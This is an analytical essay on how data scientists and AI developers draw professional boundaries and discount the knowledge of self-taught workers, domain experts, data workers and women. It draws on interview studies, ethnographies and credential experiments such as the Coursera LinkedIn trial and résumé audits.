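Employers get much of their idea of a competent data scientist from people who already hold the title. Boundary work is the sociological term for what members of an occupation say and do to mark who belongs to it. Thomas Gieryn developed the concept in the 1980s to explain how scientists set science apart from activities such as religion and politics. As Prietl and Raible recount in *Claiming Universal Epistemic Authority* (2023), Gieryn saw boundary work as part of a struggle for "credibility, prestige, power, and material resources". When data scientists win that struggle, the people they exclude lose credibility, whether or not they deserve to.

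Researchers who interviewed data scientists or watched them at work found people who praise self-teaching but look down on colleagues for using the wrong tools or doing the wrong tasks.

### Self-teaching as an ideal

In *Data Scientists' Identity Work*, Avnoon (2021) analysed 56 in-depth interviews with data scientists, data science professors and managers in Israel. Her interviewees took pride in intensive self-learning, knowing many theories and picking up new fields easily. They also saw themselves as bridging the gap between scientists and engineers, and as combining technical and social skills. Avnoon borrows a distinction from the sociology of culture between the omnivore, who enjoys both opera and pop music, and the snob, who accepts only one. Her interviewees gave omnivorous generalists a higher status than specialists.

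Avnoon (2025), in *The data science epidemic*, writes that data scientists have built their profession on open access rather than a monopoly. She thinks this helps explain why so many other fields have taken up their methods. A profession built on open access ought to suit someone who learned statistics from free courses.

However, Goretzki, Messner and Wurm (2023) note in *Magicians, unicorns or data cleaners?* that Avnoon's interviewees ranked mathematics, computing and statistics above the other skills they claimed to value. An experienced nurse who has learned some programming also has wide knowledge, but most of it would rank low by that standard.

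Self-teaching can also mean different things depending on whether someone has a degree. Goretzki and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists between 2018 and 2020, most of whom they found by searching LinkedIn for people with that title in Austria and Germany. Most held degrees in subjects such as physics, statistics or computer science, and some had doctorates. One described having to keep up with research papers that come out almost daily. This kind of self-teaching adds to a physicist's doctorate, but someone without a degree has to rely on it as a substitute. A manager who sincerely admires self-taught colleagues may therefore be thinking only of those who also have degrees.

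### Analysts, Excel users and weekend courses

Several of Goretzki and colleagues' interviewees explained their job, without prompting, by saying how it differed from a data analyst's. They said analysts produce charts and dashboards but rarely build statistical models. One called analysts "much more superficial in their understanding of statistics". Yet much of the interviewees' own work was cleaning and preparing data, and they stressed this to managers who expected too much of them.

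Goretzki and colleagues treat the talk of sophisticated modelling as partly an aspiration. If they are right, data scientists and analysts may differ more in status than in their daily work. An analyst could then lose credibility because of a job title her employer happened to choose. Analysts might describe the difference differently, but the study covers only data scientists.

Data scientists in Poland also judged people by their software. Żulicki (2024), in *Are They Doing Artificial Intelligence?*, studied them from October 2016 to May 2019. He interviewed 26 people, spent about 295 hours at 47 meet-ups, workshops, courses and other gatherings, and completed a postgraduate programme in data analysis and programming. He wanted to identify the activity that makes somebody a data scientist. He first proposed "problem-solving" with data and code, but learned that this was a business cliché.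 He then compared data scientists with cooks, since an amateur at home and a chef in a five-star hotel both cook. He concluded that all data scientists write code to process, analyse and model data.

By that test, a hobbyist who writes code belongs, whatever her education, and an analyst who works only in Excel does not. Żulicki interprets data scientists' jokes about using Excel for data analysis as a way of setting a boundary. The data scientists have a technical point, because Excel can handle only fairly small tables. But a person's choice of software is weak evidence of how well they understand the data. For example, a warehouse manager who has kept stock figures in a spreadsheet for ten years may know which of them are wrong.

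Żulicki's interviewees never told him directly that coding was the test of who belonged to the occupation, because to them it was obvious. He worked it out by writing code alongside other people and then discussing his interpretation with those he had interviewed. He admits that, as a beginner fascinated by programming, he may have exaggerated its importance. His experience suggests that researchers who only conduct interviews could miss other unspoken rules.

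Some university professors rank people in data science by the kind of work they do. Prietl and Raible interviewed 19 data science professors in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, for an average of two hours each. The field was growing quickly there, and universities advertised 146 data science chairs between 2015 and 2021. One professor contrasted the data analytics that businesses do with her own subject, which she called "really the science behind it". Some also gave more prestige to inventing methods than to applying them. A professor at a university of applied sciences said she was definitely not among the top researchers, whom she described as the people working on new algorithms.

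Another professor feared that the field would promise too much, and that people might come to believe they could take a weekend course on Coursera, an online teaching platform, "and then everything works". A weekend is surely not enough. But people might judge the same course differently depending on who took it, seeing a physicist as admirably curious and someone with no degree as a dabbler. This is a guess, but an experiment could test it.

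### A vague title and a hiring panel

In 2021 Dorschel and Brandt compared how academia and business in the United States and Germany classified data scientists. In a later article, *Data science's cultural construction* (2024), Brandt says they concluded that the ambiguity of the role advanced its professional recognition. A vague title is useful to a university that wants students and to a company that wants to look modern, because each can give it a convenient meaning.

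Definitions of data science may leave out some kinds of knowledge. In *Envisioning Higher Education*, Saner (2019) examined study programmes, policy documents and business reports in Switzerland. He found that universities there presented data science mainly in economic and technological terms, which leave no obvious place for what a care worker or a farmer knows.

Vagueness also causes trouble for applicants. One of Goretzki and colleagues' interviewees called job advertisements "often ludicrous" because the same title covered people who only make dashboards and people who only write programs. If the advertisement doesn't define the job, the people interviewing applicants have to decide what it involves.

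Grommé, Ruppert and Cakici (2017), in *Data Scientists: A new faction of the transnational field of statistics*, describe how interviewers assessed applicants for data scientist posts in government. Their team began fieldwork in 2013 at five national statistical offices and two international organisations. In 2015 they followed a statistician while she and two other civil servants conducted the interviews. Each applicant was interviewed for 45 minutes to an hour and took a multiple-choice test that covered basic statistics. The interviewers separately scored eight categories of skill from one to seven, then agreed on a final mark. In most categories their scores were identical or one point apart.

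This procedure has strengths, since everyone took a test and the panel asked about skills directly. But one interviewer remarked that someone with a quantitative PhD, or with experience of statistical programming, could pick up skills they seemed to lack at the interview. A panel that reasons this way judges some applicants on what they might learn and others on what they already know. The reasoning may be sound, but a self-taught applicant has also shown that she can learn, and the panel has to recognise that. The interviewers' close agreement doesn't show that they were right, because they may have shared the same assumptions.

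The interview also gave applicants a chance to sound like insiders. When the panel asked what they had learned from projects with very large datasets, one man answered, "use fewer programming languages". Grommé and colleagues interpret this as a sign that he knew a common complaint among practitioners that some projects use new tools for the sake of it. Someone who had learned alone at home could have the same technical skill without knowing the complaint.

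### How an open occupation can still exclude

People with free evenings find it easier to live up to the ideal of self-teaching. Grommé and colleagues also observed a data camp where 20 participants and seven mentors stayed on a university campus for a week, working through dinner and late into the night. The participants practised new software, but they also acquired what the researchers call sensibilities, such as patience with messy data, a taste for attractive graphics and an appreciation of algorithms. Some of these help with the work, because a good graphic can reveal a pattern that is hard to see in a table. They also help a person come across as a data scientist. A parent who can't leave home for a week misses both the software practice and the chance to acquire these sensibilities.

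For *The emergence of the data science profession*, Brandt (2016) observed public events in New York City's technology scene for three years from 2012. He found that "data nerds", as he calls them, drew heavily on formal knowledge but largely defined their work informally. They persuaded one another with examples, so newcomers had no published standard to meet. Mary Jackson knew which classes NASA required and could ask a court to let her attend them, but someone who makes a poor impression at a meet-up has no formal decision to challenge.

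Some data scientists have noticed the problem themselves. For his 2024 article, Brandt collected 1,025 tweets by hand from 395 accounts between March 2017 and March 2020, then downloaded a larger set of 752,815. In one tweet, a data scientist warned that people who hire data scientists mainly look for versions of themselves, which fits Anderson's argument about familiarity. The writer of another tweet accepted that many good data scientists have doctorates, but thought that studying for one was "negative preparation" for the work. But Brandt began with the accounts of people he had come across at the New York events, so the tweets are evidence of what well-connected data scientists thought, not of whom employers chose.

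Free time, an earlier science degree and fluency in the occupation's style can therefore make someone seem more credible, even where nobody asks for a data science degree. Someone who knows enough statistics for the job may still be doubted because they have never been to a hackathon. The interviews and observations make such cases plausible but do not document an employer rejecting a competent person for these reasons.

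### People who refuse the title

*They Work with Data and Do Some Science* (2023) draws on 43 interviews at an educational measurement company in the United States, where managers encouraged staff who worked with data to call themselves data scientists. It reports that many of the staff kept their established professional identities instead. The preliminary findings point to conflicts over tasks, roles and tools. Data professionals without the title have therefore not always been excluded from the occupation. But these staff already belonged to another respected profession, and a self-taught newcomer may not.

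National statisticians had reservations too. In 2015 Walter Radermacher, the head of the European Union's statistical office, proposed the "iStatistician", who would have a data scientist's analytic skills but would also win public trust and deal with political issues such as privacy. Some of the statisticians who discussed a draft of Grommé and colleagues' chapter wanted offices to retrain their existing staff rather than create posts for data scientists. So data scientists can be the outsiders in a statistical office, with others questioning their competence.

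### Gender harassment and credibility

In the studies of identity, data scientists mostly describe what they value in a colleague. In *The revolution will not be supervised*, Carrigan, Green and Rahman-Davies (2021) report how some data scientists treat women who already work in the field. Their ethnography in the United States combines interviews, notes from technology conferences, public statements by industry leaders and Carrigan's experience working for a large technology company. They define gender harassment as verbal, physical and symbolic behaviour that conveys hostility towards women and non-binary people, and link it to epistemic injustice.

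Several of their examples directly concern credibility. Men told women they were "a diversity hire" or asked who they had slept with to get an internship. Women reported that men stole their ideas or credited other men with their work. One participant described a mentor with more than 30 years in the field whose colleagues ignored what she said and whose employers promoted less experienced men over her. She had left one large technology company for that reason.

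The remark about the internship fits Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice well, because the speaker assumes that a woman could not have earned her place by ability. The mentor's case, which is reported second-hand, suggests that even 30 years of experience may not protect a woman from such doubts. Carrigan and colleagues also quote a researcher who was tired of being asked whether she had done the work herself. This question could be especially damaging for a self-taught woman, because her code may be the best evidence she has, while a graduate facing the same suspicion could still point to her degree.

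Carrigan and colleagues are less convincing when they call a bystander's silence a form of epistemic injustice. They retell an account by the data scientist Kristian Lum of a professor, whom she calls "S", who harassed and assaulted women at conferences. A male colleague who had witnessed an assault talked about cautioning his female students but did not confront S. He had seen what happened and did not doubt it, so he failed more from a lack of courage than from disbelief.

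They also suggest that harassment at work is connected with the way technology companies collect personal data without meaningful consent. They point out similarities between the two, but these do not establish that one leads to the other. Their evidence on credibility is stronger, although a collection of incidents cannot show how common such treatment is or whether men without credentials meet similar disbelief.

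### When software can write the code

Data scientists worried about easier tools before generative AI became popular. In *When digital technologies enable and threaten occupational identity*, Vaast and Pinsonneault (2021) followed an online data science community over time. They found that digital technologies sustained the occupation but could also make it obsolete, and made data scientists both more distinctive and more like other workers. Goretzki and colleagues explain that as tools become easier to use, other people may be able to do the work. Members of the community found temporary compromises between these pressures.

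Żulicki and Goretzki's team both finished their fieldwork before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. AI systems can now write an analysis script from a description in plain English. The warehouse manager with the spreadsheet could use such a system to produce the kind of code that marked people as insiders in Żulicki's study.

This might open the occupation to her, but data scientists could also start to judge people by something else. *Data-Based Craft*, by Hopf, Joshi and colleagues, draws on 65 interviews to describe data science as a craft in which people shape data, models and products. If craft judgement replaces coding as the test, the manager may finally get credit for knowing which figures are wrong. But a job interviewer can't check judgement as quickly as code, and might rely more on degrees. Interviews from before 2022 can't show which outcome is more likely.

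### People who never got in

Nearly all of this research is about people who already had a place in or near the occupation. Goretzki and colleagues searched for the job title, which excluded anyone who had failed to get it. Seventeen of the 19 professors in Prietl and Raible's study had permanent posts. Żulicki sought variety and included some people who did not work in data science, but he acknowledges that most of his interviewees went to meet-ups and conferences.

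Suppose 100 people teach themselves data science and ten of them find jobs. A researcher who looks for data scientists on LinkedIn can meet only those ten, who can all truthfully say that self-teaching worked. They cannot explain what happened to the other 90. Some may have lacked ability, run out of money or met an interviewer who disliked their accent. Others may never have applied because they assumed that nobody would take them seriously.

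Interviewees may also say they value non-formal knowledge more than they do in practice. A manager who praises self-teaching might always choose the applicant with a doctorate without noticing the pattern. Grommé and colleagues did observe a panel assessing applicants, but they could not know how those it rejected would have performed in the job.

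## Workplace studies: whose knowledge counts in building AI

People hired to work on an AI project may still find that their colleagues ignore what they know. Studies of AI workplaces since the 1980s describe one pattern in which the people building a system accept as knowledge only what they can turn into rules, numbers or code. They overlook other kinds of knowledge, and the people who hold it lose standing as a result.

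The anthropologist Diana Forsythe gave an early account of this mechanism. She observed and interviewed AI researchers who were building expert systems in several academic laboratories. These programs of the 1980s and 1990s reasoned with rules drawn from specialists.

### How expert systems left things out

*A systematic review of the applications of Expert Systems (ES) and machine learning (ML) in clinical urology* describes MYCIN, an early expert system that imitated how a microbiologist diagnoses and treats infections. To build such a program, a "knowledge engineer" met with a specialist and turned their reasoning into simple rules. The engineer was usually a graduate student, according to Roy's *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, a student essay on Forsythe's findings.

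Forsythe found that the engineers thought it was obvious what knowledge was. They saw it as a set of rules that experts had in their heads and novices lacked, and they believed these rules held everywhere. *What Makes An Expert?* (2024), a review of how machine learning researchers define "expert", credits Forsythe with the criticism that developers treat knowledge as a separate object to extract from people. Social scientists tend to think that much of what experts know depends on where they work and with whom.

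In most projects, engineers relied on interviews with a single expert, whom they took to represent the whole field. They did not compare the answers with what the expert did at work. In an interview, people can report only what they are aware of and can put into words. *Knowns and Unknowns* (2023), an account of discovering what maritime surveyors know, calls the rest an "unknown known", because people use it without realising they have it. When an engineer asks for her rules, a surveyor may list the checks in the manual but forget to mention the odd smell that makes her inspect more closely.

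Forsythe wrote that this habit "deletes the social", building on an earlier argument by the sociologist Susan Leigh Star. The engineers also left things out when they described their own jobs. Widder (2024) recounts in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* that they used the word "work" only for building systems, not for meetings, grant applications, or even the interviews with experts that supplied the program's knowledge. Women in the laboratories were administrators or secretaries, so the engineers did not regard them as members of the lab. Forsythe herself lost out in a similar way. AI researchers with no training in anthropology began to use her methods, badly in her view, and she wrote that her own research funds had "dried up".

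Forsythe thought the omissions also damaged the programs. Expert systems had a reputation for falling off a "knowledge cliff", doing well on cases their rules covered and failing abruptly just outside them. Forsythe argued that the builders' unspoken assumptions were partly to blame, though the builders considered the problem purely technical. A specialist who meets an unusual case can fall back on background knowledge that the interviews never collected.

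According to Widder, this deletion kept medical systems from diagnosing illness usefully. Other evidence suggests that the failure was more limited. Roy notes that many expert systems performed very well technically, but users still resisted them. The urology review cites studies that cast doubt on whether health services were adopting expert systems at all, but it also cites systematic reviews in which computer aids improved patients' outcomes. A program that is accurate in tests can still be of little use in a clinic if it answers questions that nobody there has.

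Roy also gives a different explanation for the engineers' narrow idea of knowledge. Their software accepted only formal rules, so they came to define knowledge as whatever could be written as such rules. This would make their error closer to Fricker's innocent mistake than to prejudice, though the experts' other knowledge would have gone unused either way.

### What migraine patients knew

Forsythe also worked on a medical program whose designers tried to avoid this mistake. *An intelligent interactive system for delivering individualized information to patients* (Buchanan, Moore and colleagues, 1995) describes software that would take a migraine patient's history and then explain the diagnosis and treatment. To find out what the software should explain, the team spent 70 hours watching consultations at seven neurology sites in the Pittsburgh area. They observed 78 patients, of whom 29 had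 headaches, and interviewed another 12 people with migraine outside the clinic for about an hour each.

The neurologists had told the team that patients knew relatively little about migraine and mainly needed textbook information about its physiology and the side effects of drugs. The team had assumed the same and planned a conventional tutoring program. But the fieldwork showed that patients typically knew a great deal about migraine from living with their own attacks, whereas the neurologists had learned general principles. Patients most urgently wanted to know whether they had a brain tumour or had suffered a stroke, and were least concerned with how their drugs worked.

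Many patients never told their doctor about this fear. They may have had little chance to do so during consultations. Buchanan and colleagues cite an earlier study of 21 medical conversations in which doctors asked 91 percent of the 771 questions.

In Fricker's terms, the patients had a credibility deficit because the neurologists underestimated how much the patients knew. The study does not establish that prejudice caused this underestimation. The neurologists may simply have measured patients' knowledge against their own, and by that standard a person who can't explain what happens in the brain during an attack seems to know very little.

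The team compiled 166 things that patients wanted to know. They designed the program to address the fear of a tumour or stroke for every user, even those who did not mention it. Formal systems can therefore include some of the knowledge that Forsythe's engineers left out, if someone looks for it. Buchanan and colleagues note that few designers of medical software had systematically investigated users' needs.

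### Collecting, cleaning and labelling data

Machine learning reduced the need to ask experts for rules, because a program can learn from scans that radiologists have labelled, even if no radiologist explains how she reads them. But data workers still have to prepare the examples, and that work has generally had low status.

Hospitals undervalued the work of maintaining records before AI became common. *The Secret Life of Medical Records* (2008) examined the staff who managed paper records. These staff found and delivered the files and kept them accurate and up to date, but the nurses and doctors who used the files were unaware of this work. A developer who trains a model on old hospital records may likewise depend on corrections made by clerks whom nobody interviewed.

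Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google gave the best-known account of the problem in their 2021 paper *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*. They interviewed 53 people who built AI for high-stakes uses such as health care, 23 of them in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West African countries. They asked about "data cascades", in which an early data problem causes growing trouble later. Ninety-two percent of the interviewees had experienced at least one, and 45 percent two or more in a single project.

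Forty-three percent of the interviewees described cascades that arose because developers had to make sense of data from a field they did not know well. Thirty-two percent, including some of the same people, described cascades caused by conflicting incentives. A nurse, for example, might have to record data for an AI project on top of her normal duties for no extra pay. The percentages are based on what 53 practitioners remembered, so they don't measure how often AI projects go wrong. Still, they suggest that ignoring domain experts harms the product as well as the experts.

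Low-status work also tends to go unrecorded. Muller's *Data Silences* describes data science as a "forgettance stack", in which each group does its step and assumes the group before it supplied perfect data. Someone removes extreme values and fills in missing ones, often without writing down why, and a later analyst who sees the tidy table has no reason to ask what is missing. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher at Google, considers this neglect common in technology generally. Brown reports her view that attention to the latest innovation comes at the expense of the people who make it work in the real world.

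In *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development* (2022), Sambasivan and Rajesh Veeraraghavan examined how developers regard the people who collect their data. They interviewed and observed 68 developers who were building AI for places with few resources and relied on field workers such as farmers and radiologists for data. The models were supposed to reproduce these workers' expertise, yet the developers treated the workers as mere data collectors. When the data were poor, developers tended to think the workers were lazy, corrupt or unwilling to follow instructions. The developers' remedies included surveillance and turning data collection into a game.

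Some workers may have cut corners, but a farmer might also leave a question blank because it makes no sense for her crop. A developer who has already decided that she is lazy won't ask her why. The developers came closer to testimonial injustice than Forsythe's engineers did, because they had a low opinion of a whole group. The study is stronger evidence of those opinions than of how carefully any particular farmer worked.

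The vocabulary of data science may make it easier to overlook people such as nurses and farmers. For *Data science of the social*, Tanweer (2018) spent more than three years among data scientists at the University of Washington, whose projects ranged from DNA sequences to airline mergers. They rarely spoke of disciplines and preferred the word "domain". They often referred to Conway's diagram, so in principle they valued "domain knowledge". But they also presented data science as a method that could be applied to any domain. On that view, the method stays the same whether a project involves a nurse or a farmer.

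### Recording experts' judgement with newer AI

Large language models have revived interest in capturing what experts know. *Expert Mind* (2026) presents an experimental system for the energy industry, where senior engineers and technicians often keep decades of operational knowledge in their heads. The system records an expert's knowledge in several media and uses a language model to process and index it. Colleagues can then ask questions in ordinary language, and the model writes an answer from the stored material.

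This gives technicians' experience more weight than Forsythe's engineers might have given it, but the difficulty she identified remains. If a technician can't explain how she knows that a pump is about to fail, a recording of her explanation will be incomplete. *Tacit Signal Infrastructure* (2026) proposes that AI systems should follow experts' judgements over time, because explicit rules can't fully express those judgements.

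AI companies also pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write sample answers and grade chatbots' answers. These annotators have credentials that many other data workers lack, but they may still have trouble conveying what they know. If a doctor rates an answer three out of five, the company learns her reasons only if it asks for them and reads them.

Experts can also lose recognition after a system has absorbed their knowledge. Artz's 2026 conference paper, *When Knowledge Becomes Infrastructure*, draws on two years of building AI tools for anthropological research. Artz argues that anthropologists' knowledge becomes invisible once it is part of the software, and asks what then becomes of the knowledge worker. A technician could face the same problem if her colleagues got her advice from a chatbot and forgot that it was hers. This resembles the epistemic appropriation that Davis described,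 in which ideas spread but the people who had them lose the credit.

### Ethics work as a chore

Widder found a similar ranking of knowledge among people who deal with the ethics of AI. He interviewed 75 technologists between early 2021 and late 2023. Most worked for companies, and most lived in North America or Europe. Many contributed to open-source projects, and some were academics or activists. Fifty-seven identified as men, 13 as women and four as non-binary, and one declined to answer.

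Widder often asked interviewees which parts of their work they found exciting and which they saw as a chore. The chore they mentioned most was the paperwork for releasing a new system, which often included ethics questionnaires and model cards (short documents that explain what a model is for and how well it performs). One interviewee said this paperwork felt like something they had to do rather than something they needed to do.

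The only woman on one team, a machine learning engineer, once worked out how to get a product through the release steps. After that, her colleagues told her to do it every time. She became the person who did the paperwork, despite her master's degree and engineering title. Her colleagues may have thought this was efficient, since she already knew the procedure, but it left them free to do the work that everyone respected.

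Another engineer disliked model cards because they were "subjective". He said that someone else given the same model and data might answer the questions differently. So his team was building software to examine the model and data and fill in the card with calculated figures. He hadn't yet decided whether the process needed a person.

He was partly right. If two people measure how often a model misidentifies women and get different figures from the same data, at least one of them has made a mistake. But they might also disagree about whether the police should use the model at a protest, which no calculation can settle. Having software fill in the whole card removes the first kind of disagreement, but it also leaves no record of the second.

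Some interviewees supported their ethical points by citing outside sources. In a group discussion that Widder attended, people cited popular books such as *Bowling Alone* and, in one case, a study from "1998 or 96, something like that". He concludes that they found ethical arguments especially convincing when the arguments had an external, often scholarly source.

A man in a community of deepfake makers wanted an "objective" conversation about the technology's benefits and disadvantages. He acknowledged that about 90 percent of deepfakes were pornography, but added that no one knew how many people were making them and that they were lower in quality than the work of the professionals he worked with. His appeal to objectivity let him set aside a serious harm because no one had counted it precisely.

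### The request for different hands

One of Widder's interviewees was the only woman of colour on a team that developed virtual reality technology. People who put on the headset saw a pair of white hands in place of their own. She asked the team to offer other skin colours and to let people with one hand use the system. A well-known virtual reality product already did both.

She first tried evidence that she thought the company would respect, citing papers on the benefits of diversity and arguing that users would be more likely to come back. When this did not work, she told her colleagues how it felt to see white hands where hers should be. She worried that they would dismiss this as a quirk of her identity, so she tried not to "rock the boat too much".

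Instead of adding the features, the team made the hands grey, which she disliked as a "colorblind" solution. She recalled hearing that "nobody asked for" the features, although she had asked for them herself. Widder interprets "nobody" as no paying customer, which excluded a developer who had used the product and noticed the problem.

Her caution is a good example of what Dotson calls testimonial smothering, because she held back for fear of how her colleagues would react. The team's refusal is harder to classify, because they rejected the research papers as well as her personal experience, so they were not simply favouring codified evidence. The features may have cost too much, or the team may not have cared. It would help to know whether they had ever added something that a white colleague wanted and no customer had requested.

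Another team in Widder's study, which was developing a health app that scans the user's body, did use personal experience in its design. Team members volunteered as one another's test subjects. They recognised that a scan could motivate some people but worsen others' worries about their bodies, so they added a tutorial of several screens to prepare users for results that might shock them. The developer who described this also spoke of the team's "passion for the user, for the customer", so the team had a commercial reason to add the tutorial as well. It probably also helped that the whole team could go through a scan, whereas only one person on the virtual reality team saw hands of the wrong colour.

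Shared experience also mattered to other interviewees. In a discussion with female colleagues, one woman felt freer to talk about being harmed by technology than she did in mixed groups. Another remembered an AI ethics class where only men volunteered to discuss an article about Google and pregnancy. She had given birth, but the class gave no one an opportunity to speak from experience.

Widder concludes that quantified ethics risks gaining legitimacy "in equal and opposite measure" to the lived experience it pushes aside. His interviews support only the weaker claim that this sometimes happens, because he adapted his questions to each of the 75 interviewees and does not count how many had a concern dismissed. The preference for technical contributions also appears elsewhere, including in the values researchers state in their papers. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru reported that someone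 responded to her proposal for bringing social and cultural understanding into data collection by asking, "What was the algorithmic component of her work?"

### DataWorks in Atlanta

Most of the people in these studies had technical training or a profession of their own. DataWorks, a programme at the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta, employs people without data science training and teaches them on the job. Its organisers opened it in January 2020 to offer people from underrepresented groups a route to long-term employment and to study data science in a real workplace.

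*Exploring Approaches to Data Literacy Through a Critical Race Theory Perspective* (Johnson, Shapiro and colleagues, 2021) reports on the first four employees, three women and one man, all black and aged between 19 and 26. They worked 20 hours a week as temporary staff, at 15 dollars an hour, and learned to clean, format and label datasets for companies and non-profit organisations.

The researchers also ran workshops in which the four chose their own subjects, including gentrification, gun violence and mental health. The four found and processed data on these subjects and used it in presentations. The researchers treated them as experts in their own lived experience and hoped to give them "epistemic agency", a real say in what a group tries to find out and how.

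Johnson and colleagues found a tension between this freedom and the demands of a job. DataWorks clients normally supply the dataset and decide what should be done with it. An employee might know from her own neighbourhood that a table of rents omits informal lodgers, but a client who ordered a clean table may not want to hear about it. In community-run data projects, by contrast, residents can choose the question themselves.

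The study also found that the employees encountered racism as an ordinary part of working with data, and that their personal subjects also concerned their communities. The researchers interpreted the workshops through critical race theory, which examines how race, racism and power are related, although they had not used it to design them. Applying it afterwards made them question their own ideas of data literacy and workforce development. A programme to improve people's data literacy starts from the assumption that they lack something, and its designers may overlook what they already know.

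The workshops show that people without formal training can find and present data about subjects they know from experience. Because they involved only four employees, the workshops can't establish whether such people do better work than graduates, or how a commercial employer would treat them. The researchers had also helped create the programme they were studying, so the employees may have been reluctant to criticise it in front of them.

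### Does knowledge have to be written down?

Developers have good reasons to want knowledge made explicit. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a sound expert system reached its conclusions from known facts by explicit steps. A doctor who disagreed could find the rule responsible and argue about it. A hunch is harder to challenge and can hide a prejudice. For example, a manager who "just knows" that a self-taught applicant won't fit in can't explain his judgment, and it may not be knowledge at all.

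Organisations can also lose unwritten knowledge when people leave. *tl;dr* (2024), a paper on AI and software engineering, notes this risk even at NASA, where engineers pass important knowledge to one another informally. It also cites the Chernobyl disaster, where nobody had properly told the plant's operators about important details of the reactor's design. The designers could presumably have written those details down, so Chernobyl is an argument for better documentation and offers little evidence about skills that people can't describe.

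Written records can help people whose work goes unnoticed. Muller wants datasets to carry notes on who changed them, when, how and why, and on what remains uncertain. This would give data workers somewhere to record doubts. Some nurses who were left out of hospital information systems have tried to define their work in terms those systems could record.

Measurements can also help get powerful people's attention, because they are harder to dismiss as bad luck than a personal account of one failure. Widder calls it crucial to document disparities scientifically, and gives the example of Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who measured how facial recognition systems performed for people of different genders and skin types. A witness later cited their results in testimony before the US Congress.

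The objection is right that AI systems need a good deal of codified knowledge, but *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* also acknowledges that experts often could not articulate the knowledge behind their judgements. A team can check such judgements without turning them into rules. Suppose a surveyor predicts which of 100 ships have hidden damage, and later inspections show that she was right about 90 of them, while the written checklist was right about 75. The team has good evidence for trusting her, even if she can't explain how she makes her predictions. Goldman recommends that novices judge experts by this kind of track record.

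A track record would not have helped the virtual reality developer, because no later event could prove that white hands were wrong for her. The company could have surveyed its customers, but a survey would have missed anyone who tried the headset, disliked it and went elsewhere. On questions like this, a team has to listen to what people say about their own experience.

Widder answers the objection with what he calls "humble technical practices". He wants developers to keep measuring, but also to make clear what their methods can't reveal and direct people to other sources of knowledge about the same problem. This goes further than the usual list of technical limitations at the end of a paper. A model card for the virtual reality system, for instance, could report how accurately it tracked hands of different colours, state that these figures do not measure how people feel about the hands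 they see, and refer the reader to accounts by people who had used the system.

Widder draws on Philip Agre, an AI researcher who came to criticise his field for accepting an argument only from someone who had written a better program. Agre still wanted to build systems, but with more awareness of what technical work leaves out. Widder argues that people with more power, whether through race, gender or wealth, should be the first to share authority. He also warns that inviting people to participate achieves little if they have no say over the terms.

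A statement of limits takes little effort to write and is easy to ignore. The virtual reality team could have added one to its model card and still produced grey hands. Widder cites Dotson's point that those with the power to decide what counts as knowledge rarely have to reconsider. He therefore also supports audits led by advocates and activists from outside technology companies. One toolkit he recommends, by Peaks Krafft and colleagues, includes a flowchart and a questionnaire for people whom surveillance technologies have targeted. They can use it to question a public system without first persuading its developers that their experience counts as evidence.

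## Experiments on credentials and prestige

When colleagues ignore someone who has no degree, an observer often can't tell whether they are reacting to the missing degree or to a weakness in the work. Pay comparisons have the same problem. The American think tank Brookings reports a wage premium of 6.8 percent for workers without a bachelor's degree who hold a first job-relevant credential, such as an industry certification. But ambitious workers may be more likely both to take a certification exam and to ask for a raise.

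Experiments can separate the effect of a credential from the effect of its holder's other qualities. Researchers show evaluators the same application or paper with a different degree, employer or name attached. If the judgement changes, the changed detail caused it, but that alone doesn't prove prejudice.

### Encouraging learners to show a certificate

*The value of non-traditional credentials in the labor market* (Athey and Palikot, 2024) reports a randomised trial with about 880,000 people who had just earned certificates on Coursera. All of them lived in developing countries or had no college degree, and they had taken courses in business, computer science, data science or information technology. Half received up to two messages urging them to add the certificate to their LinkedIn profile, which they could do in two clicks. The other half received no message and had to copy a link by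 hand to add theirs.

Everyone in the trial had already passed a course, so the two groups had the same skills on average. Eight to twelve months after each learner entered the trial, Athey and Palikot checked the LinkedIn profiles of the roughly 40,000 who had given Coursera their profile address. The messages had raised the share who displayed the certificate by 2.8 percentage points. They had also raised the share who reported a new job by 1.0 point, from about 17.3 percent in the control group, and the share who reported a new job in technology or management by 1.2 points, from 12.7 percent.

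These effects are small partly because most people ignored the messages. To estimate the effect of sharing a certificate, Athey and Palikot essentially divided the messages' effect on jobs by their effect on sharing. Among learners who shared their certificates because of the messages, sharing raised the chance of a new technology or management job by an estimated 36 percentage points, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 59 points.

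The calculation also assumes that the messages helped people only by getting them to show the certificate. A message that began "Do you want to boost your career?" might have prompted some people to apply for more jobs as well. Athey and Palikot found that the messages did not lead people to write longer profiles. In the one monthly batch where the messages hardly affected whether people shared the certificate, they did not raise employment either. Both findings support the assumption, but nobody counted how many applications people sent.

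The learners with the weakest job prospects seem to have gained most. Athey and Palikot used education and work history to predict who would find a job without help. In the bottom third, the messages raised the share with a new job by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 11 percent. In the top third, the estimate was 0.4 percentage points, which is consistent with no effect. The difference between the two groups is also uncertain.

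If the certificates caused the extra jobs, employers had been underrating some of these learners simply because they could not see what the learners had achieved. That would be a credibility deficit with no sign of prejudice. It also suggests that employers give some weight to a short online course, though the trial can't show whether that weight is right.

The trial is fairly close to data science, since 30 percent of the learners with LinkedIn profiles had earned a data science certificate. But any job whose title contained a word such as "software", "data" or "manager" counted as a "technology or management" job. Just over half of the learners with LinkedIn profiles reported a bachelor's degree or higher, because people in developing countries could take part whatever their education. The results are therefore only partly about people without degrees.

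### Invented applicants

In a résumé audit, researchers send invented applications to real job advertisements and count the replies. *The Value of Postsecondary Credentials in the Labor Market* (Deming, Yuchtman and colleagues, 2014) reports an audit of business and health jobs in the United States, with colleges assigned to the résumés at random. Applicants with a business degree from a for-profit online college were 22 percent less likely to get a callback than those with a similar degree from a non-selective public college. For health jobs that did not require a certificate, applicants with one from a for-profit college were 57 percent less likely to get a callback than those with one from a public community college.

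In the published version, Deming and colleagues add that for-profit credentials did not have this disadvantage in health jobs that required an outside mark of quality, such as an occupational licence. Employers therefore seem to have doubted the colleges' teaching, but not when an independent body vouched for the applicant. That looks more like a use of evidence than contempt for the applicants, although the experiment did not measure whether for-profit graduates were less competent. Data scientists have no licence that could settle such doubts.

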